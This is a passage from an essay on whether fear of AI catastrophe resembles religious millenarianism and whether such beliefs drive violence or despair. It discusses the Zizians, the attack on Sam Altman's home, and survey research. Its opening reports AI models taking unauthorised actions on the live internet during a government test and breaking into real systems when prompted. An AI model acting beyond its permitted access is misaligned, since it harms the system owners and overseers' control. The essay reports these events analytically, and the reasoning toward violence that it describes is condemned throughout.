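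Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a case that a misconfiguration does not explain. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, the Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately given it internet access.

These incidents help to answer Andreessen, who argued in 2023 that AI has no goals and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replied that the people who built the Chernobyl nuclear plant did not want it to melt down, meaning that a disaster can happen without anyone intending it. Similarly, the models that broke into real systems did not have to be alive or hate the systems' owners to do so.

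Andreessen could answer that a melted reactor does not resist the workers who seal it in concrete. To kill everyone, an AI would probably have to keep pursuing something while people tried to stop it, and an accident during a test does not show that it would. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* also points out that neither these break-ins nor OpenAI's would have happened without prompting. The testers had told the models to break into something and run them without the safeguards that public versions have.

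The incidents therefore show that developers cannot yet make models reliably stop where they should, but not that future models will be able to escape human control or that better training will fail to fix the problem. The evidence for the utopian hope is even weaker, since nothing in METR's measurements or Anthropic's review suggests that anyone will stop ageing or upload a mind.

Even good evidence does not entirely remove the suspicion that belief in AI risk is religious, because people can approach evidence religiously. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes researchers and investors studying METR's chart with "Talmudic intensity", some of them looking for confirmation of what they already believed. It also reports that METR grew out of another AI safety nonprofit, works one floor below the AI Futures Project, and receives free computing credits, but no money,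 from the big AI companies. A critic may feel that the believers are assessing their own claims. But METR is more open to criticism than most prophets. It publishes its methods, and Marcus and Witkin could make their objections largely because it had admitted the limits of its tests.

### Does it matter who is worried?

Advocates often mention Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped to invent the methods behind current AI. In October 2025, both signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Other signatories included Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. The signatories plainly do not all belong to one sect, and few can have got their views from discussions on an old transhumanist mailing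 list.

This is a fair answer to anyone who says that only a small, odd group fears AI. It does not answer the charge that the fear is structured like a millenarian belief, because many people can hold such a belief. Christianity has had more than a billion followers, and many of them have expected the Second Coming. Wide appeal might even support the critics, since people everywhere seem to like stories about the end of the world.

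Hinton and Bengio's expertise is more relevant than the number of people who agree with them. They know how neural networks learn, which bears on whether developers can control these systems, but they are no better than other people at predicting what governments will do. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun, who is not worried in the same way, so citing two of the three prizewinners does not settle the matter. Amodei understands LeCun to believe that a model trained to follow instructions would not do something dangerous unprompted, because there is nowhere for such an impulse to come from. A critic who attributes Hinton's fear to religious feeling would also have to explain why LeCun, after a similar career, does not share it.

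People who say they are worried about AI may also be worried about different things. Amodei notes that the public seems far more concerned than policymakers. He thinks people are right to worry about losing their jobs but wrong to worry about how much water AI uses. An advocate who counts everyone with either worry as a supporter exaggerates how many people agree that AI might cause extinction. Someone who fears for her call-centre job may never have thought about superintelligence, and expects neither an apocalypse nor a perfected world.

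Religious leaders who fear AI can help risk advocates deny that this fear is religious, though they may seem awkward allies. Critics such as Thelot say that fear of AI expresses religious anxieties that people have repressed, an explanation that works best for people who have given up religion. Benanti already has a doctrine of the last things, which he has not repressed, and it does not include a badly trained machine ending the world, so he presumably worries about AI for some other reason.

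## Do expectations of salvation or doom lead to violence or passivity?

Some critics care less about whether predictions of paradise or extinction are true than about what they might lead people to do. Even a correct warning could drive someone to violence or leave them too discouraged to act.

### How high stakes could seem to justify violence

Critics fear that someone who expects a catastrophe could reason their way to violence. This person believes that the catastrophe would destroy something of almost unlimited value and that, if it is coming soon, elections and public debate may be too slow to prevent it. They then think of a violent act that might make it less likely. Even a tiny reduction in the risk seems to outweigh the harm, however terrible the act, so the ordinary rule against hurting people appears not to apply.

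In his 2016 book *Here Be Dragons*, Olle Häggström used an extreme example to warn against acting on calculations of expected future lives lost. The CIA tells the American president that a madman somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone on Earth. On Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, the expected loss is ten billion lives (10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10¹⁰). Germany has a little over 80 million people, so a president who followed the arithmetic would destroy the country with nuclear weapons.

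Émile Torres stresses the hope of utopia more than the fear of catastrophe. If a movement expects a paradise for countless people and thinks that good ends can justify bad means, there is no obvious limit on the harm it could justify. Torres notes that earlier movements committed atrocities in pursuit of utopia. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks recommended that countries stay ready, as a last resort, to use force against another country that was about to endanger humanity.

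Someone who cares only about the eight billion people now alive, and believes they will all die within a few years, could follow the same reasoning without assuming a utopia or trillions of future people.

The argument's weak point is the claim that violence would help. Enormous stakes increase the expected harm from a mistake as well as the expected benefit from a success. Suppose an attack on a laboratory had one chance in a million of preventing extinction and two chances in a million of causing it, perhaps by discrediting people campaigning for safety laws. By the same arithmetic, the attack would result in an expected loss of ten billion lives.

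The reasoning also fails for anyone who thinks that killing innocent people is wrong however much good it might do. Even people who judge acts by their consequences have reason to adopt a firm rule against violence. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that human judgement is easily corrupted, so people who feel that a good end justifies a terrible act should distrust that feeling.

### Hughes's puzzle

In 2012, James Hughes asked why people who thought a disastrous Singularity was likely seldom did more than give a few dollars to research on friendly AI. In the film *Terminator 2*, by contrast, Sarah Connor has a vision of machines waging nuclear war on humanity and sets out to kill a scientist whose work will lead to it. Hughes suggested that the men drawn to these ideas had not grown up with guns or served in the military, saw the computer as their tool for changing the world, and rarely lived near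 enough to one another to plan anything.

Hughes expected violence to come from other people. He argued that even an uncommon apocalyptic belief can be dangerous if a small group decides that ordinary laws are pointless and that its own actions have historic importance. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, killed three people and injured 23 with bombs because he thought technology threatened human nature. In 2011, anarchist opponents of nanotechnology claimed responsibility for attacks in several countries, and their list of targets included Yudkowsky's institute and the investor Peter Thiel. Hughes thought that religious and far-right groups, some of which already included killer robots and posthuman elites in their stories of the end times, would probably start attacking transhumanists too.

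Hughes may have overlooked a simpler explanation for the inaction: most people who feared the Singularity thought violence was wrong or would not work. Belief in a coming end is not enough to make people violent. If a third of American adults expect the world to end in their lifetime, more than 80 million people hold that belief, and hardly any of them attack anyone.

### The Zizians

The Zizians are a small, cultlike group, mostly of young computer scientists. Outsiders named them after Ziz LaSota, whom authorities describe as their apparent leader. The Independent's *Members of Zizians group attend hearing ahead of Maryland trespassing trial* links them to six deaths since 2022. In November 2022, members allegedly attacked their landlord in California, and he shot one of them dead. Weeks later, another member's parents were killed in Pennsylvania. The landlord was killed in January 2025,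 and three days later a US border agent and another Zizian died in a shootout in Vermont.

The group grew out of circles that worried about AI. According to *Is Ziz LaSota de nieuwe Charles Manson?*, an article in the Dutch magazine *Nieuwe Revu*, LaSota moved to the San Francisco area in 2016, read LessWrong and met rationalists there. She considered AI the world's most important problem. After reading about Roko's Basilisk, she wrote that she had come to believe hostile AIs would torture her until the end of the universe if she kept trying to save the world, but she was willing to continue. The magazine reports that she came to praise violence as the only way to save the world, and that more moderate rationalists grew afraid of her.

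They had reason to see her as an opponent. In 2019, police arrested LaSota and three others who had blocked the way to a retreat held by the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation with close ties to MIRI. By early 2023, members of LessWrong were circulating a public alert about her.

The killers' motives are much less clear. The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* reports that members seem to share radical beliefs about veganism, animal rights and gender identity as well as AI. In February 2026, seven people with ties to the group were in jail awaiting trial, including a woman who has pleaded not guilty to murdering the border agent. LaSota plans to represent herself in a federal gun case (Fenton, 2026, *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*). She has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors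 have not charged her over any of the deaths (Moise, 2026, *Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține că este abuzat în închisoare*).

The Zizians had guns and lived close together, which Hughes thought was not true of most believers in the Singularity. But the deaths involved a landlord, a retired-age couple and a border patrol, none of them engaged in building AI, so they don't look like an attempt to stop it. The case fits Hughes's broader point better. LaSota seems to have believed that she had an extraordinary part in saving the world, and a group that believes this about itself may come to think that ordinary rules don't apply to it.

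### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The second case is closer to what critics fear. The federal *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), sworn by an FBI agent, alleges that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco at about 3:37 a.m. on April 10, 2026. It set fire to the top of a gate but hurt nobody. At about 5 a.m. he allegedly struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside.

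Police found a three-part document on him. According to Villalobos, it said that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and listed the names and apparent addresses of AI executives, board members and investors. He had written that if he was going to urge others to kill, he must "lead by example". One part discussed "our impending extinction". Another told Altman that surviving would be a sign from the divine that he should redeem himself.

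These passages follow the reasoning from high stakes to violence quite closely. He also seems to have thought time was short. eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could ‘Lead to Human Extinction’* quotes an earlier online post of his: "We are close to midnight, it’s time to actually act." There is no promise of a posthuman paradise in any of these passages, so Torres's version of the argument, which stresses utopia, fits the case less well than the version based on fear.

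His lawyer gives a different explanation. In May he pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson, and she blamed a mental health crisis, "not any desire to harm", according to Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). In July she said he had been suffering from acute psychosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Both explanations could be partly true, since a person in a psychotic crisis may build on fears he already has. It is also unclear whether he acted alone. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in June police were looking for a young woman who had telephoned his hotel on his behalf, and thought she might be a co-conspirator.

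Violence over AI does not require a belief in extinction. Three days before the attack on Sam Altman, someone reportedly fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis councilman and left a note reading "no data centers", according to Duffy's *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*. A person can hate a data centre for its noise or its effect on electricity bills.

### How risk organisations responded

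The main AI risk organisations immediately condemned the attack on Sam Altman's home. The head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026).

The suspect had belonged for about two years to the public Discord server of PauseAI, a group that wants to pause advanced AI development. PauseAI said in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that he posted 34 messages there, had no role in the group and attended none of its events. None of the messages explicitly called for violence, but moderators had warned him about one that they found ambiguous. Stop AI, a separate protest group, told reporters that he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned. He stopped posting after he was told that it would.

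Duffy reports that Stop AI removed its co-founders in 2025 after they made "provocative statements regarding violence". In November 2025, OpenAI told employees to shelter in place after a man threatened to attack staff at its San Francisco offices, according to Fortune (2026).

Yudkowsky responded to the attack on Altman with a practical argument as well as a moral one. He argued that if one company lost its chief executive, its researchers would carry on there or move to a rival. He thinks only an international agreement can stop superintelligence, and that terrorism makes one harder to reach. He distinguishes vigilante attacks from the force states would use to enforce a treaty, because a state can announce its rules in advance and anyone can avoid punishment by obeying them. This does not fully answer a reader who thinks governments will never act, though that reader would still need a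 reason to think a firebomb would help.

In 2021, Orazani and colleagues pooled laboratory experiments in which people read news articles about violent or nonviolent protests. Nonviolent protest raised support for the protesters' cause by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and violence had no detectable effect. The experiments did not measure whether protests changed the law. Doug McAdam, a Stanford sociologist whom Duffy interviewed, says that a violent fringe has sometimes made a movement's moderates look more credible. Violence may therefore not always harm a cause, but this evidence does not show that it would prevent a catastrophe.

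The attack also started an argument about how people talk about AI. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) reports that Altman wrote that fear of AI was justified but asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that some criticism of AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. One of his colleagues publicly objected to treating all critics as "doomers", then softened this objection after reading the full interview.

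Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that almost all the leading people who fear extinction from AI have condemned violence for years. He admits that it will become harder to explain how dire the situation is without encouraging threats or attacks. Anyone who issues a warning they believe to be true faces this problem. A doctor who tells a town that its water is poisoned may prompt somebody to attack the factory owner, but the town still needs to know. The doctor can reduce the risk of violence by explaining the lawful remedies as clearly as the poisoning.

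### What a survey found

Isolated cases can't show how such beliefs usually affect people. To study the question more broadly, the psychologists Billet, White, Shariff and Norenzayan (2026) developed a questionnaire in six pilot studies with 2,079 people in the United States and Canada, then gave it to 1,409 American adults. This main sample included Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion.

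The questionnaire measures five things:

- how soon people think the end will come
- whether they think humans will cause it
- whether they think God or another supernatural force will cause it
- how much influence they feel they have over it
- whether they think it will ultimately be good or bad

Each participant then read about one kind of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. The technological risks included unregulated AI. Participants rated how serious the risk was and how much harm from it they would tolerate, and said whether they would support extreme action against it.

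People who thought the end was near saw the risks as more severe and were more supportive of extreme action. Those who thought humans would cause the end also saw more risk, according to *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026). UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, a release from the university where Billet did the research, adds that people who held both beliefs supported more extreme action. People who expected a divine cause were less willing to support preventive measures.

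Risk advocates say that humans would cause the disaster, that it may come soon, and that people can still prevent it, much like the believers in Wojcik's category of avertable apocalypse. If the survey's pattern applies here, people who accept this message should tend to support drastic measures rather than wait passively. But the researchers defined "extreme action" as measures such as spending a huge share of the national budget on the problem or imposing martial law, and did not ask about firebombing. Supporting an emergency programme against pandemics is not a step towards attacking a virologist, though Cremer and Kemp would see a danger in public support for martial law.

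The researchers were puzzled to find that people who thought the end of the world would turn out well were more tolerant of risk, yet also more willing to support extreme action. Billet told DW that people who believe they have a personal role in the apocalypse, and that utopia will follow, can tolerate threats that others find distressing. This might describe some people who build AGI better than it describes those who warn against it, but nobody has tested that.

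The study found correlations, so it cannot show how belief in AI risk affects people. People who are already anxious about global dangers may be more likely to expect the end of the world. Billet and his colleagues controlled for neuroticism, conservatism, conspiratorial thinking and religious fundamentalism, which makes some other explanations less likely but does not rule them all out. Only about 280 participants (1,409 ÷ 5) read about technological risks, and their general beliefs about the end of the world may have had nothing to do with AI.

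### Peter Thiel and the Antichrist

Opponents of risk advocates can use end-times language too. In autumn 2025, Thiel gave private lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist, the deceiver whom many Christians expect before Christ returns. According to recordings reviewed by the *Washington Post*, he said the Antichrist of this century would be a Luddite who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer". He meant the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky, whose institute Thiel had once largely funded.

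Thiel argues that the Antichrist will come to power by talking constantly about catastrophe and offering a world government as protection. The core of his argument is a secular worry, which Bostrom shares, that a government strong enough to stop AI everywhere might become a tyranny. But calling the people who propose such a government forerunners of the Antichrist doesn't show how likely that tyranny is.

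Thiel's argument also creates the same danger that critics see in warnings about AI. Someone who believes that Yudkowsky is helping to bring about the final tyranny may think the stakes are too high for ordinary limits to apply. Thiel did not call for violence, and no attack appears to have followed from his lectures, but critics who hold risk advocates responsible for what their most disturbed listeners might do should apply the same standard to him. Hughes had expected religious conspiracy theorists to cast transhumanists as servants of the Antichrist, but he did not predict that Thiel, a rich backer of transhumanism, would say something similar about people who wanted to slow technology down.

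### Fatalism and despair

Most people who are convinced that AI will kill them are probably more likely to give up than to become violent. Billet thinks dread of a climate apocalypse has similarly made young people less motivated to prevent it or to have children. Hope can make people passive too. Someone who is sure that a superintelligence will soon cure every disease may see little point in campaigning for a better hospital.

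People's reason to try to prevent a disaster depends on how much they can reduce its probability, so a high probability is not in itself a reason to give up. If a treaty would cut the risk from 95% to 50%, people have far more reason to work for one than they would if the risk were 10% and nothing could change it. But people do not always reason this way, and those who hear that the risk is 95% may stop listening before they learn that a treaty could reduce it.

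Yudkowsky tried to deal with this in a post of April 1, 2022, proposing a strategy of "death with dignity". He thought humanity had almost no chance of surviving, and suggested that people measure their efforts by how much those efforts raised the logarithm of the odds of survival. On this scale, raising the chance from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 counts for about as much as raising it from 1 in 10 to 2 in 10, so there is always something worth doing. He denied that dignity meant accepting defeat and warned against desperate schemes. The scale may help someone who has already lost hope, but a reader could easily remember only that a leading researcher had given up on survival.

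Despair and violence can both come from the belief that no lawful action will work. PauseAI argues that without organised, peaceful movements there would be more "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone". This is plausible, though it is a convenient argument for a group that organises protests, and belonging to its server did not stop the man accused of attacking Altman's home. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* similarly argues that people who think they can restrain AI companies through votes and laws are much less likely to turn to violence. Altman also recommended the democratic process after the attack, but *Platformer* points out that OpenAI fought legislatures' attempts to regulate AI and lobbied against California's safety bill SB 1047.
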